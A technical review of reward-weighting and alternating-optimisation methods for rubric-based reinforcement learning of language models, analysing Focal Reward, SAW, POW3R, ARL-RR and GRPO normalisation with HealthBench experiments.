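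Focal Reward gives more weight to a criterion that the policy keeps failing, while under SPARD a quality that isn't improving loses weight to those that are. A quality that has improved and then levelled off keeps its extra weight until others improve, because a gain of zero makes $w_k\exp(\eta Q_k)$ equal to $w_k$. If $Q_k$ measures the gain since the previous update, the gains add up, and the weights depend on total progress since the start of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, a quality that rose by 0.5 and then levelled off would have 4.5 times the weight of one that never moved.

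With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SPARD averaged 50.03 over seven benchmarks, compared with 48.46 for uniform weights. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 63.69, compared with 62.17. SPARD also gives more weight to the types of prompt that best separate responses on the favoured qualities, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward weights.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets weights without using earlier batches. It weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, over all responses in the current batch. In a tool-calling experiment with one reward for correctness and one for format, the correctness reward levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, when the model was only starting to learn the format. SAW therefore moved weight to format. It raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in four combinations of model and algorithm, for example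 from 32.6% to 33.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. These figures are averages over repeated tests and don't capture the variation between training runs.

Dividing by the mean makes the weights depend on a criterion's wording. If 5% of responses contain misinformation, "contains misinformation" has a coefficient of variation of 4.4, while "avoids misinformation" has a coefficient of 0.23. The two versions separate the responses equally well, but SAW would give "contains misinformation" 19 times as much weight before rescaling.

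In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, published in September 2025, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer two methods, depending on whether people have stated their preferences. If they have, the method leaves their weights alone and multiplies the whole reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV),$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the hypervolume that the latest version of the policy adds. With two objectives, hypervolume is the area of all the score pairs that at least one saved version matches or beats. If a saved version scores (0.8, 0.5), a new one that scores (0.6, 0.7) adds 0.12 to the area, and the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.68.

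The method improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four of nine comparisons with fixed weights on mathematics problems. With REINFORCE, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% when the weights prioritised accuracy, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.8% when the weights were balanced. Three of the nine comparisons use GRPO, where the factor should have no effect if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation in the usual way. Differences of one or two points in those runs would then be due to chance, which makes similar differences in the other comparisons less convincing.

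When there are no stated preferences between objectives, Lu and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much training on each objective improves overall performance, and adjust the weights accordingly. In training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, this method produced better trade-offs between accuracy, length and clarity than three sets of fixed weights. Unlike the hypervolume factor, the method changes the balance between objectives, so GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel its effect.

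### Impossible, mislabelled and trivial criteria

None of these signals distinguish a criterion that is hard because the policy has something to learn from one that is hard because the criterion is bad. The table shows how three of the methods would multiply the weight of a yes-or-no criterion, depending on how many of eight responses meet it. The Focal Reward values are for responses with equal shares, and the POW3R values are only the contrast $g_j$. For SAW, the eight responses stand for the whole batch.

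| Responses that meet the criterion | Focal Reward | POW3R | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Focal Reward gives the highest multiplier to a criterion that no response can meet. This does no harm if every response scores 0, because the criterion then can't affect any comparison. But on a scale from 0 to 10, a judge will probably give some failures a 1 and others a 2, and those arbitrary differences would get the highest multiplier. Huang, Zhao and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that a criterion's useful signal grows with the room left for improvement, but this assumption is false for an impossible criterion.

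A mislabelled criterion is more dangerous when the judge occasionally marks a response as meeting it. If the judge wrongly passes one response in a batch of 512, SAW gives the criterion 23 times the weight of one that half the responses meet. Training would then strongly push the policy to repeat whatever misled the judge. POW3R is safer here because rare verdicts lower its contrast measure and its limits restrict how much the weight can change. Huang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify a judge's biases.

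*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) adds conditions that a criterion must meet to affect the update. With eight responses per prompt, its reliability must be at least 0.8, at least six responses must have valid scores, and the standard deviation of its scores must exceed 5% of the scoring range. An excluded criterion's weight isn't redistributed within its group, so one remaining criterion can't take over the weight of several bad ones. These conditions remove many impossible and unreliable criteria, but they can miss trivial ones, which a judge can assess very reliably.

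To catch trivial criteria, a team needs evidence of whether meeting them improves the response. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), which builds preference data rather than rewards, splits the responses to a prompt into those that satisfy a criterion and those that violate it. A separate evaluator scores the responses without relying on whether they met the criterion. The method drops the criterion for that prompt if the difference between the two groups' mean scores is too small compared with the variation within the groups. This should remove a criterion requiring primary sources in a poem, but it could also remove an important medical criterion if the evaluator fails to detect a wrong dose. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise the criteria as well as to reweight groups of them, while preserving the original rubric's intended requirements.

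### When adaptation overrides importance

Focal Reward can also sharply reduce the weight of a good criterion. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 1 point for mentioning a minor detail. Seven of eight responses recommend the ambulance, and only the eighth mentions the detail. The multipliers in the table reduce the 10 points to 0.16 and the 1 point to 0.77. If the responses are otherwise equal, the eighth now scores higher than the other seven, even though it is the only one that leaves out the ambulance.

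If this failure became so common that only half of the responses recommended the ambulance, the multiplier for that criterion would be 16 times as high. Waiting until a failure is common before raising the weight may be acceptable for style, but not for emergency advice.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues found that focal weights ended up similar whether they started from uniform or predicted weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They regard this as robustness, and it does protect a team whose initial weights are poor, but it also gives a team with good reasons for its weights less control over what the policy learns.

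He et al. suggest multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but a large enough coefficient of variation can still outweigh any priority. Limits like POW3R's give a firmer guarantee. If every multiplier stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio between the weights of two criteria in the same category can change by a factor of at most three, so a 10-to-1 priority remains at least 3.3 to 1. A team could also fix the weights of essential criteria and adapt only the others.

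Such limits keep every criterion in the reward throughout training. Alternating optimisation by design omits this safeguard, giving all the weight to one meta-class at a time.

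## Alternating optimisation step by step

Lan and colleagues at Amazon proposed this kind of training in March 2026 as Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Rewards (ARL-RR). The policy learns from accuracy criteria alone for a while, then from completeness criteria alone, and so on. This avoids having to decide how much weight each class of criteria should get relative to the others. Lan and colleagues also expect it to prevent good scores on other criteria from masking failures on critical ones.

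### The algorithm

ARL-RR works as follows:

1. Before training, the team sorts every prompt's criteria into $M$ meta-classes. On HealthBench these are the benchmark's five axes.
2. The team picks the active class, either from an order set in advance or with a search.
3. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge checks them against the criteria in the active class only.
4. Each response's reward is the weighted average within that class. If $C_m$ is the set of the prompt's criteria in class $m$, the reward is

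$$R_m = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k c_k}{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k}.$$

5. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages within each rollout group and updates the policy.
6. After one pass through the training data, called an epoch, the algorithm switches to another class and continues from the current policy.

Lan and colleagues used batches of 32 prompts, so one pass through their 4,000 training conversations takes up to 125 batches. Each batch leads to four parameter updates. The policy can therefore change 500 times before it learns from a different class.

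Within a stage, the reward is still a weighted sum, so a response can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting others in the same class. In one HealthBench conversation, an emergency physician asks about the current guidelines for treating cardiac arrest. Eight of the accuracy criteria carry positive points, for a total of 60. A response that gets the depth of chest compressions wrong misses 10 points but can still earn the other 50.

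Two methods with similar names, Rubric-ARM (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) and Rubric-ARROW (Jiang, Dong and colleagues), alternate between training two models. They train a judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then train the rubric writer while the judge stays fixed. Both models learn to reproduce known preferences between pairs of responses, and neither method trains a policy on one class of criteria at a time. *MetaRubric* alternates between training the policy and adjusting the rubric.

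### Shared classes for changing criteria

Every prompt has its own rubric, so alternating between individual criteria would be as impractical as calculating a gradient for each one. Meta-classes give all prompts a common set of objectives to alternate between. Lan and colleagues argue that conventional multi-objective methods don't work directly on rubrics because the criteria differ from prompt to prompt, but this objection doesn't apply to decoupled normalisation.

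For datasets that lack axis labels like HealthBench's, Lan and colleagues give a language model the conversation, the criteria, the names of the five classes and a worked example. The model must assign exactly one class to each criterion, based on its whole content rather than its opening words, and choose the closest class if none fits. Policies trained with these labels did slightly worse than those trained with the experts' labels, but better than those trained on a weighted sum.

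The classes overlap. In the cardiac arrest rubric, the criterion "mentions waveform capnography" (monitoring the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out) counts as accuracy. The penalty for failing to mention it counts as completeness, so the two stages train partly the same behaviour. In another rubric, about taking a herbal supplement with blood pressure medication, a response with any factual error fails the context-awareness criterion. Accuracy can therefore affect the reward outside its own stage, but only on prompts whose rubric has such a criterion.

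*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* describes a more flexible way to group criteria. A language model sorts each question's criteria into "capability channels" and links the channels to a list shared by all questions in the field. It can leave a channel unlinked if there is no reliable match, so an unusual criterion isn't forced into a class where it doesn't belong. An unlinked channel still contributes to the reward for its question, but not to the method's estimates of what the policy can do across questions.

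### Prompts with no criterion in the active class

If a prompt has no criterion in the active class, the formula for $R_m$ divides zero by zero. An implementation can skip the prompt or give every response to it the same reward. Either way, the policy learns nothing about the quality of its answers to that prompt until the next stage.

The paper's table of rubric lengths gives a count of 1,491 for accuracy and 4,536 for instruction following, out of 5,000 conversations. If these are the numbers of conversations with at least one criterion of that type, an accuracy stage would get no signal from about 70% of the data.

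But the counts are almost certainly attached to the wrong classes. Each criterion belongs to one class, so multiplying each class's mean rubric length by its count and summing should give the total length of all the rubrics. The printed counts give 13.3 million characters, while the mean length over the whole dataset implies 16.8 million. The totals agree to within 0.3% only if 1,491 belongs to instruction following, 2,810 to communication quality, and either 4,423 or 4,536 to accuracy. The training times also fit this correction, since the instruction-following epoch was the shortest of the five.

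On the corrected figures, about 10% of conversations give no signal in an accuracy stage, compared with 70% in an instruction-following stage. This is less worrying for a medical policy, but it makes some stages much less efficient than others. Equal numbers of epochs also don't give the classes equal amounts of training, because accuracy gets about three times as many useful prompts per epoch as instruction following.

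*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* avoids the problem by choosing a target separately for each question, from the channels present in its rubric. Before each update, the policy answers the question several times, and the method estimates its score $S_c$ on every channel. If a channel has a link to the shared list, this estimate also draws on the policy's record on other questions. The target is the channel with the largest shortfall,

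$$h_c = \max\left(0, \frac{\tau - S_c}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed performance threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a score of 0.6 gives a shortfall of 0.25. The method then starts from an equal average of all the channels' advantages and adds extra credit for progress on the target. The other channels stay in the reward, so the policy can't neglect them freely while it works on the target.

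### Classes that contain only penalties

HealthBench's negative points create a second gap in the formula, because a rubric with many positive points overall can still contain a class with only penalties. In the cardiac arrest rubric, the only completeness criterion is the penalty for failing to mention capnography.

Under its instructions, the judge marks a negative criterion as met if the response commits the fault. Suppose the penalty for leaving out capnography is worth $-w$ points. A response that leaves it out gets $R_m = (-w)/(-w) = 1$, while one that mentions it gets 0. If the formula is applied literally, the completeness stage trains the policy to omit an important safety check. With the full rubric, the penalty works as intended because the other criteria keep the total weight positive.

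Negative weights can cause the same reversal in Gunjal and colleagues' formula, but splitting a rubric into small classes makes it more likely. Lan and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that every class has a positive share of the total weight, which excludes their own example. Their code may handle the signs differently from the formula. Anyone who reimplements the method could prevent the reversal by using Mahmoud and colleagues' rule or by phrasing the penalties positively.

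### Searching for the next class

Lan and colleagues found that the order of the classes affected the final score, so they added a search that chooses each class during training:

1. Starting from the current policy, the algorithm trains one trial copy on each of the $M$ classes, using only a fraction $p$ of the data.
2. It evaluates the trial copies and finds the class that produced the best one.
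3. It trains on that class with the full dataset.
4. It repeats the search from the resulting policy. Any class can win again, including the one it has just trained.

The search adds a fraction $p$ to the training time if all the trial copies train in parallel on separate hardware. The increase in GPU hours is larger, because the $M$ trials together process $M \times p$ times as much data as a full stage. With five classes and $p = 20\%$, this is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the search roughly doubles the computation. Training would also take about twice as long if the trials ran one at a time. The search also requires evaluating five policies per stage, or 75 over the 15 stages in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

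The search is greedy, meaning it looks only one stage ahead instead of comparing all of the roughly 30 billion possible sequences of five classes over 15 stages. It may therefore never choose a class that helps little now but makes later stages more effective. Short trials are also noisy for rare classes. When $p$ is 10%, a trial uses 400 conversations, of which only about 120 are likely to have an instruction-following criterion.

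To pick a winner, the search also needs a single score for each trial policy. If that score is the usual weighted total over all criteria, the original weights between classes come back into the method. They no longer determine which response gets reinforced, but they help determine which class the policy trains on next. (The trials should use different prompts from the final test, or the search could favour orders that happen to suit the test prompts.)

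### The schedule as a hidden weighting

Let $W_m$ be the total weight of the criteria in class $m$ and $W$ the total weight of the rubric. The standard weighted sum is then

$$R = \sum_m \beta_m R_m, \qquad \beta_m = \frac{W_m}{W}.$$

ARL-RR keeps the weights inside each $R_m$ but drops the shares $\beta_m$. In the herbal supplement rubric, accuracy has 5 points and context awareness has 4, so their shares in a weighted sum are 56% and 44%. With alternation, each class determines the whole reward during its own stage. The effect is larger in the cardiac arrest rubric, where one completeness criterion gets its own stage and nine accuracy criteria share another. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that single criterion can produce advantages as large as those from all nine.

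Each class's influence over the whole of training now depends on how often the policy visits it. Suppose each criterion in the four-response example is its own class. The table shows the advantages in each stage, their average over one visit to each class, and their average over visits in the ratio 5:3:2.

| Response | Accuracy stage | Completeness stage | Communication stage | Average, equal visits | Average, 5:3:2 |
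|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| y2 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| y3 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| y4 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

When each stage is visited equally often, the complete, well-written but wrong answer y2 gains the most probability, and the accurate answer y1 becomes slightly less likely. The accuracy stage strongly favours y1, and nothing can compensate for a wrong answer during that stage. But the other two stages don't score accuracy and push the policy back towards y2, so compensation still happens between stages rather than within one reward.

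Visits in the ratio 5:3:2 give exactly the same advantages as decoupled normalisation with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Accuracy needs more than 46% of the visits to put y1 ahead of y2. A team that uses alternation to avoid choosing weights therefore still has to choose how often to visit each class, even if it chooses to visit them all equally. Visit shares are also less precise than weights, because 15 stages only allow steps of about 7%.

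In all three runs that Lan and colleagues inspected, with $p$ at 10%, 20% and 30%, the search chose each of the five classes exactly three times, even though it was free to choose the same class repeatedly. It therefore changed the order of the classes but left their shares equal. Lan and colleagues call this surprising. Random choices would produce such an even split in a run of 15 stages only about 0.6% of the time. One plausible explanation is that the model has less left to learn from a class just after that class's stage, so the search tends to choose a different one next, but that wouldn't guarantee exactly equal shares.

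### Why the average is only approximate

The averages in the table assume that the policy samples the same four responses in every stage, with the same probabilities. This is a first-order approximation. Let $g_m(\theta)$ be the update direction for class $m$ when the policy has parameters $\theta$, and let $\eta$ be a small step size. One step on class 1 followed by one step on class 2 moves the parameters by

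$$\eta g_1(\theta) + \eta g_2\big(\theta + \eta g_1(\theta)\big) \approx \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 J_2\, g_1,$$

where $J_2$ contains the derivatives of $g_2$ with respect to the parameters, and everything on the right is evaluated at the starting point. The first term is the same as for training on both classes together. The second describes how the step on class 1 changes what the policy learns from class 2, and it depends on which class comes first.

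With one small step per class, the second term is tiny. ARL-RR takes up to 500 steps before switching, so the policy may produce very different responses by the next stage, and the approximation no longer predicts the result reliably.

The change could help if the policy learns to answer correctly almost every time during the accuracy stage. The completeness stage will then mostly compare correct answers with each other, so there will rarely be a complete but wrong answer to reward. But the change could also do harm. If longer answers score better on completeness and also contain more mistakes, accuracy can decline for a whole epoch, because the judge is then checking accuracy only where the classes overlap.

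Switching classes after every batch instead would keep training much closer to the first-order result, and alternation would behave like decoupled normalisation spread over several batches. The long stages therefore most clearly distinguish ARL-RR from a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards. In their theoretical argument for the method, however, Lan and colleagues show that the reward varies less when it averages several classes than when it comes from one, which doesn't depend on the length of the stages.

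## Does averaging criteria weaken the learning signal?

Lan and colleagues argue that a weighted sum gives different responses rewards that are too similar. A response that scores well on accuracy but badly on completeness gets a middling total, so the totals in a rollout group tend to be closer together than the scores within one class. They expect this smaller spread to slow learning and offer it as an explanation for ARL-RR's results.

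### The variance-contraction theorem

As before, the weighted sum is $R = \sum_m \beta_m R_m$, with positive shares $\beta_m$ that add up to 1. The theorem assumes that every class reward has the same variance $\sigma^2$ over the responses to a prompt. It also assumes that the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between any two classes is below some number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\Big(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\Big) < \sigma^2.$$

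The proof starts from the variance of a sum:

$$\text{Var}(R) = \sigma^2\sum_m \beta_m^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{i \neq j}\beta_i\beta_j\rho_{ij} < \sigma^2\sum_m \beta_m^2 + \rho\sigma^2\sum_{i \neq j}\beta_i\beta_j.$$

Because the shares add up to 1, $\sum_{i \neq j}\beta_i\beta_j = 1 - \sum_m\beta_m^2$. Substituting this gives the first inequality. With two or more classes, $\sum_m\beta_m^2$ is less than 1, which gives the second.

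For $M$ equally weighted classes, the factor in brackets is $\rho + (1-\rho)/M$. The bound is smallest when the classes are nearly uncorrelated and have similar weights, and it approaches $\sigma^2$ when one class has almost all the weight.

The assumption of equal variances is essential. Suppose two uncorrelated classes have variances of 0.25 and 0.01. Their average has a variance of (0.25 + 0.01)/4 = 0.065, which is 6.5 times the variance of the second class. Without the assumption, the only guarantee is that the weighted sum varies no more than the most variable class. A class that the policy has nearly mastered has little variance, so training on it alone could produce a smaller spread of rewards than training on the weighted sum.

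### The measured variances

To check the theorem, Lan and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each HealthBench prompt from Qwen3-4B, without training it, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. They calculated the variance of each reward within each group of 16, then averaged over the prompts.

| Reward | Average variance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
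| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |

The class variances are fairly similar, so the equal-variance assumption is reasonable for this model's averages before training. The mean class variance is 0.182, and the variance of the weighted sum is 55% of that. With five equally weighted classes, this implies a typical correlation between classes of about 0.44. This estimate is rough because the weights differ between prompts and many rubrics lack some of the classes.

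The figures are also surprisingly high. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of 16 of them can't exceed 0.27, and it reaches that value only if half are 0 and half are 1. An average of 0.20 would mean that most groups are close to this extreme, although Tyagi and colleagues found that more than a third of criteria don't separate the responses at all. The numbers would be easier to explain as standard deviations, which would imply a correlation of about 0.13. Either way, the weighted sum varies least.

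Lan and colleagues cite research in which more diverse responses improved reinforcement learning, and they use reward variance to measure that diversity. But every row of the table describes the same responses, so the comparison can't show that one reward leads to more diverse responses than another.

### How GRPO cancels the contraction

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and the formula in Lan and colleagues' paper includes this step. In the four-response example, the weighted sum has a variance of 0.017, compared with 0.19 for accuracy and 0.25 for each of the other two criteria. After the division, the advantages from the weighted sum and from each criterion all have a variance of 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows more generally that if the algorithm uses the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group of $G$ responses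 always add up to $G-1$, unless all the rewards are tied.

Variance can still be informative after this division, because it partly reflects how evenly a group is split. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for a yes-or-no reward, the GRPO update from one prompt is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-),$$

where $k$ is the number of responses that pass. The vectors $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the passing and failing responses more likely. The factor in front is the reward's standard deviation, so evenly split groups tend to produce larger updates.

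But a weighted sum can have a small variance and still split the group evenly. If it gives half the responses 0.4 and the other half 0.5, it has 1% of the variance of a yes-or-no reward with the same split. Both rewards produce the same advantages, −1 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half.

Averaging does reduce each class's share of the update. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when GRPO normalises a weighted sum of rewards, the advantage is the sum of the individually normalised rewards, each multiplied by $\beta_m\sigma_m/\sigma_R$. Here $\beta_m$ is the reward's weight, $\sigma_m$ is its standard deviation, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. For five equally weighted classes with equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.44, this coefficient is 0.27, compared with 1 for a class trained in its own stage.

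This comparison makes alternation look better than it is, because the other classes also affect accuracy. Under the same assumptions, the accuracy reward has a correlation of 0.74 with the advantage from the weighted sum. With alternation, the correlation is 1 during the accuracy stage and 0.44 during each of the other four, which averages 0.55. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the weighted sum therefore makes about a third more progress on each class per step. This estimate ignores what happens over hundreds of steps in one stage, but it means that variance contraction alone is no reason to prefer alternation under GRPO.

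### Where a smaller variance can slow training

Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. Mishra and colleagues show that the size of the gradient in these versions scales with the reward's standard deviation. A variance of 0.10 instead of 0.182 would make the gradient about a quarter smaller.

A team can undo a uniform reduction by multiplying the advantages by a constant. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the mean and multiplies by 6. Common optimisers such as Adam also adjust for the size of the gradient. But a smaller reward would still count for less relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, unless the team reduced that penalty too.

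Even standard GRPO usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which can slightly reduce the advantages when the variance is very small. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) uses $10^{-8}$. With the example's standard deviation of 0.13, this reduces the advantages by less than one part in ten million.

The best theoretical support for Lan and colleagues comes from a paper they cite. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance can slow training even when the reward ranks every response correctly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

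$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is that of the initial policy's responses. Reducing the variance from 0.182 to 0.10 would raise this minimum time by about 22%.

The theorem applies to language models that choose each token with the usual softmax function. It assumes exact gradients, infinitesimally small steps, and a policy that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drift. It doesn't include division by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't apply directly to the algorithm that Lan and colleagues used. The theorem also gives only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

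Razin and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, whose scores were on a common scale, and used another reward model to stand in for true quality. After one pass through the data, the increase in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses. A reward that ranked responses perfectly but had a variance of 0.11 did worse than less accurate rewards with variances of 0.31 to 0.63.

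They ran some further tests with GRPO and concluded that the theory's implications also hold for GRPO. This is probably because their reward models differed in which responses they separated, as well as in scale. In preliminary tests, multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends, and they warn that doing so also amplifies noise.

Razin and colleagues also suggest that combining several reward models can make a low-variance reward less likely, presumably because one model may give different scores to responses that another scores alike. The same could be true of combining classes of criteria, which is an argument against Lan and colleagues' use of the paper.

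### Useful variance and judge noise

High variance is not always useful, because it can come from a judge's errors. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would give a single yes-or-no criterion a variance of about 0.25, more than any reward in Lan and colleagues' table. Real judges are much more accurate but still make many errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five models' verdicts with science experts' pass-or-fail labels. The models' macro-F1 scores, which are out of 100 and give equal weight to accuracy on passes and fails, ranged from 74.5 for GPT-4o-mini to 81.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

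Averaging reduces this noise. If the judge's errors are independent and have a variance of $\tau^2$ on each criterion, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the error in the weighted sum is

$$\tau^2\,\frac{\sum_k w_k^2}{\big(\sum_k w_k\big)^2}.$$

For ten equally weighted criteria, this is a tenth of $\tau^2$. For the three criteria in the four-response example, it is 38%.

Yazdani and colleagues use a measure that separates signal from noise better than variance does. It is the squared rate at which a score rises with quality, divided by the score's variance among responses of equal quality. Multiplying the score by a constant changes its variance but not this ratio.

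A simpler ratio shows what averaging does to the classes. Suppose each of $M$ equally weighted classes has the same variance in true quality and the same variance in independent judge error. If the true scores of any two classes have correlation $\rho_s$, averaging multiplies the ratio of true variance to error variance by

$$1 + (M-1)\rho_s.$$

For example, suppose a class reward has a variance of 0.18, of which 0.12 is true and 0.06 is error. With five classes and a correlation of 0.5, the average has a true variance of 0.072 and an error variance of 0.012. The total variance falls by more than half, but the ratio of signal to noise rises from 2 to 6.

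Here "signal" means quality averaged over the classes. If a team cares only about accuracy, differences in writing quality are also a distraction, so the team may prefer the accuracy score even though that score is noisier.

The formula also shows that Lan and colleagues' concern is justified when $\rho_s$ is negative, for example if the only accurate answer is badly written. Averaging then cancels the true differences faster than the errors, and GRPO divides by a small standard deviation that is largely noise. The measured variances suggest positive correlations on average, but part of that correlation may come from the judge's halo effect, and errors that affect several criteria in the same way don't average out.

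Dividing by the standard deviation, like decoupled normalisation, can enlarge differences that are only noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives an extreme case in which one of eight rewards is higher than the rest and gets an advantage of 2.47, however small the difference. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the reward was continuous and noisy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster improvement after removing it. Without the division, a smaller variance in the weighted sum is useful because it gives less influence to groups in which the responses hardly differ.

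### Tied groups

Averaging also affects how often a whole group ties and so gives GRPO no signal. If a policy meets a yes-or-no criterion with probability $p$, Bay and Yearick give the chance of a tie on that criterion as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If the policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 responses meet it and get the same score. If the reward combines five such criteria and they are independent, the chance that all 16 get the same reward falls to about 2%, because a difference on any one criterion can give them different rewards.

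Splitting a rubric into classes therefore tends to create ties. Lan and colleagues' class counts imply that an average HealthBench conversation has nearly ten criteria, spread over 3.4 classes with about 2.9 in each. Ties should also become more common during a stage as the policy masters the active class. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that in nearly all tied groups, every response met all the criteria.

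Adding rewards together can restore the signal. *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, adds rubric scores to a reward for the final answer. This gave different rewards to the responses in 32% to 42% of the groups that the final-answer reward had left tied. The effect was largest when all the answers were wrong, where it reduced the number of tied groups by up to 61%. (Some of the new differences may be judge noise.)

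Class rewards can also break ties that the weighted sum leaves. In the four-response example, the weighted sum can't separate y1 from y2, but all three criteria can. Average variance can't show how often this happens compared with the opposite case. Suppose a class reward has a variance of 0.25 on seven prompts and leaves the other three tied, while the weighted sum has a variance of 0.10 on all ten. The class reward has the higher average variance, 0.175, but GRPO learns nothing from three of the prompts. Lan and colleagues don't report how many groups each reward left tied, which would measure lost signal more directly.

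## Alternating and fixed weights in the HealthBench experiments

Lan and colleagues compared ARL-RR with a weighted sum over the whole rubric. They trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, with the same number of updates for each method, and tested them on the other 1,000. Qwen3-32B judged the responses in both training and testing. The scores are averages over five random seeds.

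| Policy | Fixed weights | Alternating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 0.026 |

The test score combines all five classes of criteria, so the fixed-weight policies had trained on the same kind of total that the test measured. They still scored lower than the alternating policies at every model size. However, alternation's advantage over fixed weights is small compared with the effect of training. The 8B model started at 0.58, and fixed weights raised its score by 0.17 while alternation raised it by 0.18.

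Lan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other model families and two other algorithms, GSPO and DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a response's probability.

| Policy and algorithm | Fixed weights | Alternating | Seconds per step, fixed / alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.696 | 0.716 | 310 / 160 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 300 / 150 |
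| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 0.748 | 0.759 | 285 / 135 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 0.752 | 0.764 | 300 / 150 |

Alternation won all eight comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen once in 256 times. The runs share test prompts and a judge, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still a poor explanation for the pattern.

The size of the gain is less certain, because Lan and colleagues state their standard errors inconsistently. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much HealthBench results vary between seeds. Its authors trained three Qwen2.5 models on medical rubrics with a weighted sum, using five seeds each, and the standard deviations of the models' best HealthBench scores were between 0.006 and 0.011. If Lan and colleagues' scores had a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, the difference between two five-seed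 averages would have a standard error of about 0.006. A gain of 0.026 would then be convincing, but the 8B model's gain of 0.011 would be less than two standard errors.

### Where the time goes

Alternation cut the time per step from 260 to 120 seconds for the 4B model and from 290 to 140 seconds for the 8B model. The policy generates the same number of responses with either method, so the time saved comes from checking fewer criteria.

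Epoch times suggest an even larger saving. An epoch with the full rubric took 37,000 seconds. The single-class epochs took 17,000 seconds for completeness, 15,000 for accuracy, 10,000 for context awareness, 7,400 for communication quality and 3,800 for instruction following. They averaged 10,640 seconds, or 29% of the full-rubric time, compared with a little under half by the step times. The accuracy and completeness epochs averaged 120 and 136 seconds per step, so the published step times may describe these slower stages.

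Every epoch includes writing the responses and updating the policy. If the time for these two steps is about the same in every stage, they take at most 3,800 seconds, the length of the whole instruction-following epoch. Judging must then take up at least 90% of the epoch time with the full rubric.

Needing fewer verdicts helps a team whose judge is the bottleneck, but the reduction doesn't depend on semantic classes. HealthBench has nearly ten criteria per conversation, so a run that checked two randomly chosen criteria per prompt would need about as few verdicts as ARL-RR.

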